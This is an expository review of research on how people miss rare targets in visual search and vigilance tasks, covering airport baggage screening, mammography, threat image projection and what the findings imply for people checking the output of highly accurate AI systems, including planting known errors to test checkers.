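Older vigilance experiments showed that people miss rare signals, but those signals were brief, so a person whose attention wandered could not go back to them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an image in a screening task stays on the screen until the person moves on. People who miss a rare target in such a task had as much time as they wanted to look for it.

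Detection may be much worse when targets are even rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed data from an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of targets from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered its detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

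Professionals show the effect too. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) had screeners search five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs, as Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners were better at finding threats in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again. Practice may have contributed, since the fifth set came last, but the screeners had also become more willing to report a threat.

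### Stricter judgements and shorter searches

A person can miss a knife in a bag because she looks at it and decides it is harmless, or because she stops searching before she reaches it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that both errors are more likely when targets are rare. People then demand more evidence before calling an item a target, and they have a lower quitting threshold, which is how long they search before deciding there is nothing to find. Their sensitivity (d′) stays about the same.

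The two losses multiply. If a screener inspects 90 per cent of the objects in a bag and flags 90 per cent of the weapons she inspects, she catches 81 per cent of weapons. If rarity lowers both figures to 75 per cent, she catches 56 per cent. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of this research, reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls, which supports the idea that they quit earlier.

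There is more evidence for a stricter criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of about 50 per cent with one of 30 per cent or less. At low prevalence, people's criteria were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

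A person who supervises a machine often watches a changing display rather than a series of separate images, so she has no search to end early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) examines this kind of search and attributes the low prevalence effect there to how strongly an item must stand out as a possible target before the observer acts on it. Preventing people from finishing early would therefore do little for someone watching a live display, though it might help someone who reviews documents one at a time.

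### What an ideal observer would do

A stricter criterion is the correct response to rarity if the aim is to make as few errors as possible. An ideal observer works out how much more likely the evidence would be if a target were present than if it were absent. She reports a target when that ratio exceeds

β = (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Her criterion, c, is then ln(β)/d′. The table gives the results for an observer with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad.

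| Prevalence | c | Targets found | False-alarm rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors if she never reports a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 159 | 500 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% | 70 | 100 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 10 |

At 1 per cent prevalence, the ideal observer misses nine targets out of ten. With the criterion that suited 50 per cent prevalence, she would miss fewer than two of the ten targets in 1,000 cases but raise 157 false alarms. Her best strategy makes only half an error fewer per 1,000 cases than never reporting a target, so judged by the number of errors, her work is almost worthless.

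The measure is usually unsuitable for safety work, where a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the ideal observer finds 44 per cent of targets at 1 per cent prevalence. If a miss is 99 times as bad, its greater harm offsets the rarity of targets in β, and the ideal observer again finds 84 per cent.

Real observers at 1 per cent prevalence find far more than a tenth of the targets. One reason is that the targets in many experiments are easier to recognise than a d′ of 2 implies. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports an experiment in which people found 90 per cent of targets at 50 per cent prevalence and 69 per cent at 2 per cent prevalence. Their false-alarm rate fell from 0.7 to 0.06 per cent. Both pairs of averages give a d′ of about 3.7. At that d′, an ideal observer that weighted misses and false alarms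 equally would still find about 80 per cent of targets at the lower prevalence.

People's criteria also move less than they should. In the same data, c rose by about 0.8, while the ideal rise was 1.0. The seriousness of a miss can't explain this difference if it is the same at both prevalences, because it then lowers the ideal criterion equally at both. The term "sluggish beta" describes this tendency to adjust too little, which also appeared in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments with an aid, but doesn't explain it.

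*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) suggests an explanation. People who notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms will report fewer targets, but those who notice only that they have been answering "no" more often may doubt themselves and report more. Which effect is stronger should depend on whether people learn that they were wrong.

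In one experiment, people saw dots that ranged from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 10 per cent without warning. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they received feedback on every answer, but more willing when they received none. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who had just finished the feedback condition kept their strict criterion when the feedback stopped.

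In the pooled data too, feedback after every case was associated with a larger shift in criterion. But without feedback, people searching through pictures have generally become somewhat stricter or stayed the same, whereas people doing the dot task became more lenient. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for jobs in which people seldom learn of their mistakes.

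### Slips that people can correct

Fleck and Mitroff argued that when nearly every answer is "no", people press the "no" key so quickly and habitually that they sometimes recognise the target just after pressing it. They did not think most of these misses were failures to see the target.

Twenty participants searched for tools among up to 18 objects on each screen. They completed 200 trials at 50 per cent prevalence (the share of trials containing a tool), 200 at 10 per cent and 1,000 at 2 per cent. Half of the participants could reverse their previous answer by pressing another key during the next trial.

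| Prevalence | Misses without a correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

At the lowest prevalence, people with the key corrected more than half of their misses. Nobody told them about their mistakes, so they must have noticed the ones they corrected. After corrections, the effect of prevalence was not statistically significant, but the miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 per cent. With ten people in the group, the experiment could not rule out a real increase of that size.

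One way to test the explanation is to force people to slow down. Wolfe's team had already done this by penalising fast responses, and misses stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff replied that keeping track of one's own speed adds a second task, and that people might have avoided the penalty by starting each search late rather than searching for longer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises the seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, which also included having two people search together. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was a burst of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback, and it also produced more false alarms.

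A better test has people search for a common target and a rare one at the same time. Habitually pressing "no" too quickly, general inattention, or ending the search too early should make them miss both equally often. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed the rarer target more often and took longer to report it when they found it. Hasty key presses cannot explain these differences, so some of the effect must come from what people look for or how much evidence they need before reporting a target.

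Fleck and Mitroff's explanation remains plausible for work at a similar pace. Their participants took less than three seconds per screen on average, and airport screeners take three to five seconds per bag. A clerk who approves hundreds of AI outputs an hour with a single key may also realise a moment too late that one was wrong, and a button to reopen the last case would be a simple remedy. But radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and Fleck and Mitroff accepted that quick slips are unlikely to explain why radiologists miss cancers. They doubted that low prevalence caused these misses at all, because a large laboratory study of radiologists in 2003 had found that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy.

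### Cancers hidden in a clinic's ordinary work

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 test mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The cases had invented names and matching records, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a single session, where the prevalence was 50 per cent.

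The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session. They wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27 per cent in the session, a difference that was not significant.

Many of the missed cancers were visible. Of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, all six radiologists in the session found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The second result is weaker evidence, because six readers had six chances to find each cancer and the clinic had only one.

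These rates correspond to a rise in c of about 0.4 from the session to the clinic. An ideal observer with the radiologists' sensitivity, weighing misses against false alarms the same way in both settings, would have raised c by about 2.6 and would then have found only about 8 per cent of the cancers. Rarity therefore influenced the radiologists far less than it would have influenced an ideal observer, and patients were better off for it. The radiologists' d′ was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 against 1.8, as one would expect if they searched less thoroughly there. But with only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

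The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that a lack of effort does not explain the extra misses in the clinic, because radiologists should have been more motivated there, where they believed the patients were real. But flagging a healthy case in the clinic would ordinarily lead to more tests for the woman, whereas in the laboratory session it had no consequences. This could have made the radiologists more cautious in the clinic even if cancer had been equally common in both settings. Evans and colleagues could not remove this difference. A clinic where half the patients had cancer would not be a normal screening clinic, and a laboratory session at 1 per cent prevalence would have required thousands of healthy mammograms.

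The result also does not contradict the 2003 laboratory study, which measured accuracy across all possible criteria, so a change in the criterion alone would not have affected its main result. The same researchers reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence as expected from a shift in criterion.

### Computer-aided detection of rare cancers

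Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas of a mammogram for a radiologist to inspect. This does not fully solve the problem of rarity, because although a marked image is much more likely than an average one to contain a cancer, cancer is rarer among the images left unmarked.

Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 mammograms show cancer, and the software marks 90 per cent of the mammograms with cancer and 10 per cent of those without.

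| | With cancer | Without cancer | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Unmarked | 10 | 8,910 | 0.11% |

Cancer is about a ninth as common among unmarked images as among all images. If the reader's evidence is independent of the software's, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally would report 42 per cent of the marked cancers and less than 1 per cent of the unmarked ones. Without the software, she would report about 10 per cent of all cancers. The software therefore nearly quadruples the number of cancers she finds, but she would miss almost all of those it fails to mark.

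Someone who studied only the unmarked cancers would conclude that the software had made her complacent, although she is responding correctly to the odds. Real readers shift their criteria less than she does, so they should miss fewer of the unmarked cancers, but still more than they would without the software.

The psychologist Melina Kunar examined how best to use computer-aided detection software in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Much of the software in use places a conspicuous mark directly on the breast tissue in the image. Software can instead give a yes-or-no verdict on the whole image, and *The message matters* (2024) found that changing this recommendation affects how well people detect rare cancers. Predicting how many cancers readers will miss therefore requires knowing how the software presents its advice, as well as its accuracy and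 the prevalence of cancer.

People's beliefs about prevalence and their own mistakes also affect how readily they report a target. In another of Kunar's experiments, which Caruso and colleagues describe, people searched mammograms for rare cancers and after each block received feedback that exaggerated how many they had missed. They became so ready to report cancer that the usual prevalence effect reversed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) also reports benefits from misleading feedback and from people's own motivation to do well. If people can shift their criterion this far without any change in prevalence, they are probably responding to their beliefs about their errors as much as to how often targets appear. A hospital could hardly deceive its radiologists this way for long, and every false report of cancer would mean further tests for a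 healthy patient.

### When the rare target is a machine's mistake

For someone checking AI output, prevalence is the AI's error rate. If the AI improves from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy, errors fall from 10 to 1 per cent of the output, and the search experiments predict that the checker will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

The rarity of failures cannot explain all of the misses in the automation experiments. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, even though failures were equally common, on average, in both conditions.

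Rarity may, however, have contributed to the commission errors in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch's first experiment. Faults were equally common for people with and without the aid, but people without it had to diagnose every fault, while people with it only had to notice when its diagnosis was wrong, which happened once in 19 faults. An aid can therefore turn a task that people do well into a search for rare targets. To measure how many more errors people miss because they think the answers came from a machine, an experimenter could give several groups the same answers, with the same few errors, and tell one group that they came from an AI and another that they came from a person. If both groups missed the same share, rarity and difficulty would be enough to explain the misses.

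The form of an AI error is also harder to predict than that of a target in a search experiment. A screener has learned what a gun looks like, but an error in a legal summary could be an invented case, a wrong date or a missing exception. If an AI makes errors in 1 per cent of its outputs, split equally among ten kinds, each kind appears in only 0.1 per cent of outputs. In the airport-screening game, players found barely a quarter of the items that were about that rare. The comparison is loose, because a reader who checks every statement against its source doesn't need to know in advance what kind of error to expect.

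However, the prevalence effect is weaker without feedback, and checkers of AI output rarely find out about the errors they missed, so the effect could be weaker for them. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment on face matching, a task similar to checking AI output, in which people showed the prevalence effect only when they received feedback. But a checker may learn in other ways that errors are rare, such as from the developer's published accuracy or from colleagues who never find any.

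There appear to be few direct tests with current AI systems. Experiments on automation reliability vary how often a machine errs, but mostly at error rates of 5 per cent or more. Mueller's study of face-recognition software examined rare mismatches, and the baggage experiments by Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley varied how often a knife appeared, which isn't the same as varying how often the aid was wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes closer, because participants saw a generative AI tool make one, three or five errors on either easy or hard tasks. But it measured how much they would bid to use the tool afterwards, not how many errors they would catch. The two could easily diverge, since someone who has seen five errors might use the tool less but check it more carefully when she does.

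The search experiments also provide little guidance on how people monitor very accurate AI. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, and few went below 1 per cent. An AI that errs once in 1,000 outputs is well below that range.

The size of the necessary experiment partly explains the gap. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 30 per cent, an experimenter needs about 62 errors in each condition, even if every error counts as an independent observation. At an error rate of 1 per cent, participants would have to check about 6,200 outputs per condition to encounter 62 errors. At 0.1 per cent they would have to check 62,000, which would take more than 1,000 hours at a minute each. Adding errors on purpose would shorten the work, but it would also raise the prevalence that the experiment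 was meant to keep low. Planted targets can also change how people search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets helped people mainly with targets of the same kind.

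## Trials of planted errors and test signals

Many airports regularly test their security screeners with software that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener reports it. An employer could similarly test the people who check its AI output by mixing in known errors and counting how many they catch.

Employers can plant errors to measure how well people check, which is otherwise difficult because nobody knows about the errors a checker misses. Planted errors might also keep people alert by making errors less rare. These two aims conflict, because an employer who plants enough errors to change how people check no longer learns how well they would check without them.

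### Artificial signals in vigilance research

Garvey, Taylor and Newlin studied added "artificial signals" in 1959, as did Baker in 1960. A paper on training baggage screeners, *One year later*, cites the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 remark that people had often proposed the method for radar operators and factory inspectors.

Robert Wilkinson published an experiment on artificial signals the same year, and *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) describes it. People listened to tones for an hour a day and tried to tell half-second tones from slightly shorter ones. In some conditions Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals identical to the real ones, and gave people full, partial or no feedback. People detected more of the real signals when he added artificial ones, and feedback helped further. They also raised more false alarms.

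An increase in both detections and false alarms suggests that people had become more willing to report a signal, but not necessarily better at hearing the difference. In most vigilance experiments where detection declines, people's sensitivity (d′) stays the same over the session while their criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter. Reece tried to counteract this by making artificial signals more and more frequent during a session while keeping the frequency of real signals constant. People's criteria then stayed steady, and detection did not show its usual decline.

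Other early results were less favourable. Budin found in 1965 that a few artificial signals made performance more stable but that a large number made the decline worse. In 1968 Baker and O'Hanlon found no significant difference in average performance between people with and without artificial signals, although Reece thought that their signals had come too rarely to help. The studies are hard to compare because people had to report the artificial signals in some and ignore them in others.

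Increasing rewards and penalties would be simpler than planting signals, but it may not work as well. In a 1971 experiment by Williges, the frequency of signals affected people's criteria for reporting one, while rewards and penalties had no significant effect. Levine had found an effect of penalties in 1966, though his participants did not know how often signals would occur.

It is also unclear why feedback helps. Diaz and Hancock ask in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* whether feedback gives people useful information or just motivates them. If it mainly motivates them, feedback on almost any planted signal could help, but if it teaches them what to look for, the planted signals have to resemble the real ones.

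### How airports plant false threats

Airports call their version threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works for cabin baggage:

1. The software selects a picture of a weapon or other prohibited item from a library.
2. It adds the picture at a random position to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1 to 4 per cent of bags.
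3. The screener inspects the X-ray and presses a button if she suspects a threat.
4. The screen immediately shows whether the threat was a planted one. If it was, she inspects the same X-ray again without it, since the bag could still contain something dangerous. If it was not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
5. The system records a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate, often every six months.

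European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores. The patent for a *Threat image projection system* also describes using the system to show screeners new kinds of contraband as they are discovered.

The scores usually leave out false alarms. Screeners stop many bags for good reasons other than weapons, such as a large bottle of liquid, so not every stopped bag without a weapon can be counted as a mistake. A screener could therefore raise her score just by flagging more bags, and the hit rate alone would not reveal it. With a d′ of 2, she could increase her hit rate from 84 to 93 per cent by flagging 31 per cent of harmless bags instead of 16, although long queues discourage this.

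### Whether the scores predict detection of real threats

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million responses to planted images by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items past security in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of these tests.

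Screeners with higher scores on planted images did better in the covert tests. Those whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding a real item. If an average screener had a 79 per cent chance of finding an item, a screener one standard deviation above average would have about an 85 per cent chance, and a screener one standard deviation below average about a 72 per cent chance. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one set of data and no correlation in another.

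The scores are thus better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they would catch. Screeners detected a larger share of the planted images than of the items in covert tests, so an airport whose screeners find 90 per cent of planted bomb images shouldn't expect them to find 90 per cent of real bombs.

The comparison also does not show that planting images makes screeners more alert, because all of these screeners worked with planted images. To test that, an airport would have to turn the system off for some screeners and give everyone the same covert tests. The software added a threat to 2.9 per cent of the bags, which is still low by the standards of search experiments.

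A single screener's score needs many planted images to be informative. Buser and colleagues measured its statistical reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many images has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Doubling the number of images raises a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.82. Statisticians recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. In the first six months, reaching 0.8 required 159 images per screener. In the last six months it required 324, because hit rates had risen so high that the remaining differences between screeners were small. About 82 per cent of the screeners had seen fewer than 324 images in that period.

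*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends aggregating data to get a sample large enough for judging individuals. It also recommends a large library of representative items. An airport that only wants to know how its staff perform as a group needs far fewer images from each person. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, reports a study that used responses to planted images to track detection over a shift. When workload was high, the hit rate fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes and then declined faster. An airport could use this to decide when staff should take breaks, without judging any individual.

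### Recognisable fakes

Estimates of the share of planted images that look unrealistic range from about a sixth to a third. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied two common flaws in these images. In one, the threat appears to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In the other, it lies at an odd angle to everything around it.

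Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 professional screeners inspect X-rays from a set of 600, with and without threats added by the airport's software. Threats at odd angles were easier to find, but threats that passed through other objects were not measurably easier, perhaps because a screener has to notice a threat before seeing that its position is impossible. The team estimated that removing every odd angle would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent.

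A larger distortion came from the choice of bags. The software often put threats into nearly empty bags or among loose items in a tray, where they were easy to see. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag. The team recommends planting more threats in moderately complex baggage, which also reduces the visible flaws. Another option is to prepare and check complete X-rays of bags with threats inside in advance, but this works only where screeners can't see that the bag on the belt is a different one.

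Screeners can also come to remember the images in the library. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each library held about 1,000 images, which showed about 250 objects from four angles each. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images each year. Hit rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening rather than from screeners remembering the images. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

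### Bursts of common targets

Search experiments provide more direct evidence on whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the most successful remedy that Jeremy Wolfe's team tried against the prevalence effect, people searched 1,000 X-rayed bags for weapons without feedback, and only 2 per cent of the bags contained one. Ten bursts of 40 bags interrupted this work. Half of the bags in the bursts contained a weapon, and people got feedback on their answers. With this remedy, people missed no larger a share of weapons when weapons were rare than when they were common.

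The bursts required 400 extra bags and 200 planted weapons to improve the detection of 20 real ones. False alarms also rose, and d′ stayed about the same, so people had mainly become more willing to report a weapon. But in later experiments with newly trained airport screeners and with cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, bursts also increased d′.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, suggest that planting targets raises sensitivity only where the rarity of targets had lowered it. They also note that the effect of a burst of planted targets wears off within a few dozen cases, so in their laboratory version of breast screening they spread the planted targets through the whole task.

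In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. Chen and Howe asked whether one reader could do better if the time saved went into reading planted cases. Their participants, mostly students, searched noisy images for a target that was present in 4 per cent of them. In the planted condition, Chen and Howe added about seven images with a target for every ten ordinary ones, which raised the prevalence to 44 per cent. They told participants about the extra images and gave feedback only on those.

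When the target was a letter T, people with planted images probably found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms, but there was only weak evidence that their sensitivity was higher. When the target was a fuzzy disc that resembled a tumour, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 per cent, and there was no sign that sensitivity improved. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial. But they compared planted images with having a second reader, not with one reader working alone, so planting might still help a clinic that has just one reader. Each experiment also had only 14 first readers.

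Becker and colleagues had better results with an easier task. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among eleven slightly misshapen Ls. A T was present in 10 per cent of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback helped students find more of the real Ts without a measurable increase in false alarms. Some students got the extra trials in one burst, and others got them at random intervals with a T in every one, but there was no clear difference between the two methods.

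Becker and colleagues' later experiments suggest that planted trials draw attention to particular targets rather than making people more careful in general. When people searched for a T or an O, planted trials helped more with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that people looked sooner at items that resembled the planted target, but did not inspect more items or change their criterion. Wolfe's team had found a similar limit. Frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44 per cent of pictures did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent.

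### False feedback and feedback only on misses

Planted targets may work partly by changing how many mistakes people think they make. Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, tested this without planting targets. They started from the idea that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. With a d′ of 2, someone who did this would miss 16 per cent of targets if half the cases contained one, but 68 per cent if one in 100 did.

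Schwark and colleagues gave some participants false feedback that made them believe they had missed more targets than they had. These participants found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they were trying to make up for the misses they thought they had made.

An employer could get a similar effect without lying, by giving feedback only on misses. For a thesis, de Haan had 51 people search X-rays of luggage for knives, alternating long blocks in which knives were rare with short training blocks in which they were more common. People who received feedback only when they missed a knife in training were more willing to report a knife than people who received full feedback or none, and they raised more false alarms. This feedback is true but one-sided, because it leaves out false alarms.

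### Planting errors in AI output

Some proposals for AI oversight use part of this idea. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a system for submarines in which an AI investigates cybersecurity alerts and a crew member reviews its reasoning. When the crew is busy, the AI handles more alerts alone. Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could teach the crew member to approve whatever the AI produces, so they would make her periodically review a sample of its work. They have not yet tested the system.

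They expect forced review to keep her judgement of the AI accurate and to make the AI's reliability variable instead of constant, which improved monitoring in some laboratory experiments. But reviewing a sample does not change how often the AI is wrong. If the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs and she reviews 20 random ones a day, she will see an error about once every 50 days. Planted errors would give her much more practice.

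Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 AI outputs a day. One (0.1 per cent) is wrong, and her employer plants another 20 errors (2 per cent). The table shows an average day if she catches 80 per cent of both kinds of error and wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct outputs.

| | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Planted errors | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Correct outputs | 999 | 10 | 989 |

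After five days she has seen 100 planted errors. The standard error of her measured catch rate p after n planted errors is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

which is 4 percentage points for a rate of 80 per cent and 100 errors. The employer can then be fairly confident that her true catch rate for planted errors is between 72 and 88 per cent. Real errors would take 100 days to provide as much information, and someone would have to find the ones she missed. Because she misses only one in every five days' work, an auditor would have to recheck about 5,000 outputs to find each one.

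Five days of data are enough to show that a checker catches most planted errors, but not to detect a modest decline. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in her catch rate from 80 to 70 per cent, the employer would need about 290 planted errors before the fall and 290 after it. Each set would take about 15 working days to collect.

The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. It also describes how the checker works when errors are about 20 times as common as usual. An employer who only wanted to measure detection could disturb people's behaviour less by planting two errors a day for 50 days, or by planting two a day for each of ten checkers for five days, which would give the team's average.

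Sustaining attention probably requires many more than 20 planted errors a day. With 20, about 2 per cent of the outputs are wrong, and Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed about three in ten targets at that prevalence. To match Becker and colleagues' experiment, in which 25 per cent of trials were planted, the employer would have to add about 330 errors a day, which is a third more work. A smaller number might still help, since players of the airport-screening game found a much larger share of the items that appeared in 1 per cent of bags than of those that appeared in 0.1 per cent. But if the employer planted only wrong dates, Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the checker would get better at noticing wrong dates and might still miss an invented court case.

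### Costs and risks

Extra false alarms are the most consistent drawback in these experiments. Suppose planting errors raises the checker's catch rate from 50 to 80 per cent but also raises the share of correct outputs she flags from 0.5 to 1 per cent. She then catches 0.3 more real errors a day and raises five more false alarms, or about 17 for each extra error she catches. That may be acceptable if a second reviewer checks the outputs she flags. But if she replaces the correct outputs she flags with wrong answers of her own, she introduces far more errors than she removes.

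Planting errors can also lead people to discount their own suspicions. In the example, the checker flags 10.8 outputs a day that are not planted errors, and only 7 per cent of those are really wrong. If the software tells her straight away which errors were planted, she may learn that a suspicious output that wasn't planted is usually correct. Buser and colleagues report the same concern about airport screeners, who may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted threat. They recommend frequent covert tests to keep screeners expecting real threats. An employer could similarly wait until the end of the day to reveal a few of the planted errors.

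The employer could avoid this risk by never telling checkers which errors were planted, but the checkers would then underestimate the AI. An AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would appear to be right about 98 per cent of the time. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone raised its failure rate on purpose. People also already override accurate aids too often. Announcing the practice in advance, as Chen and Howe did, at least lets people allow for it.

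AI errors may be harder to fake convincingly than weapons. A mistake a person invents for a test may be much more obvious than the ones an AI makes, and checkers who recognise the style of the fakes could catch nearly all of them without reading more carefully. Reusing real errors from past audits would be more realistic, but the supply is limited. At 20 a day, a checker would see every error in a library of 1,000 within 50 working days.

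A missed planted error is also more dangerous in AI output than at an airport, where the planted weapon is not really in the bag. A false dosage in a medical summary could reach a patient. In the example, the checker misses four planted errors a day and one real error every five days, so without a safeguard, about 20 times as many errors would get through as without planting. The software would have to remove every planted error after she responded, whether or not she caught it, and give her the original output to check. If removal failed one time in 20, as many planted errors as real ones would get through.

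## Field studies of people supervising accurate AI

Employers usually record a worker's approval of an AI's output but don't know whether the output was correct. To address this, researchers in a few field studies assigned AI of known accuracy to people at random or inserted errors themselves. In most field studies, they could only observe people working with AI whose error rate nobody had measured.

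### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua assigned the accuracy of the AI at random. He hired 181 professional recruiters on a freelance platform for about an hour each. They decided which of 44 applicants for a software job to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he knew the right answer for each.

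One group of recruiters worked without AI. The other groups got AI recommendations that were right 75 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of the time or almost always, and the instructions stated how accurate each group's AI was. Recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged the 32 that counted without feedback. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

The table combines Dell'Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect with the averages for the group without AI.

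| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score that also counts confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Time per application | 20 s | 30 s | 19 s | 19 s |

The experiment is known for finding that recruiters did worse with the better of the two imperfect AIs. Their decisions were one percentage point less accurate than with the worse AI (p = 0.52), and the data are compatible with anything from about four points less accurate to two points more accurate. The gap was clearer on the score that also counts confidence, but p was still 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics Dell'Acqua controlled for.

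The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75 per cent accurate AI spent about 60 per cent longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent accurate one. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the result is better described as the worse AI increasing effort than as the better AI reducing it. A recruiter with doubtful advice has to judge the advice as well as the applicant. All four groups clicked on the applications about equally often, so the extra time probably went into thinking about the information rather than uncovering more of it.

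Dell'Acqua did not report how many of the AI's errors recruiters caught, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If the two AIs were exactly 85 and 75 per cent accurate on the applications that counted, recruiters rejected about half of the better AI's wrong recommendations and about 95 per cent of the worse one's. They also rejected 22 per cent of the better AI's correct recommendations and 31 per cent of the worse one's. The 95 per cent is surprisingly high for people who were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own, so both estimates of the catch rate are doubtful. Even if recruiters did catch far fewer of the better AI's errors, complacency need not be the reason, because the applicants it misjudged may have been harder for people to judge too.

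### Whether the recruiters should have trusted the AI more

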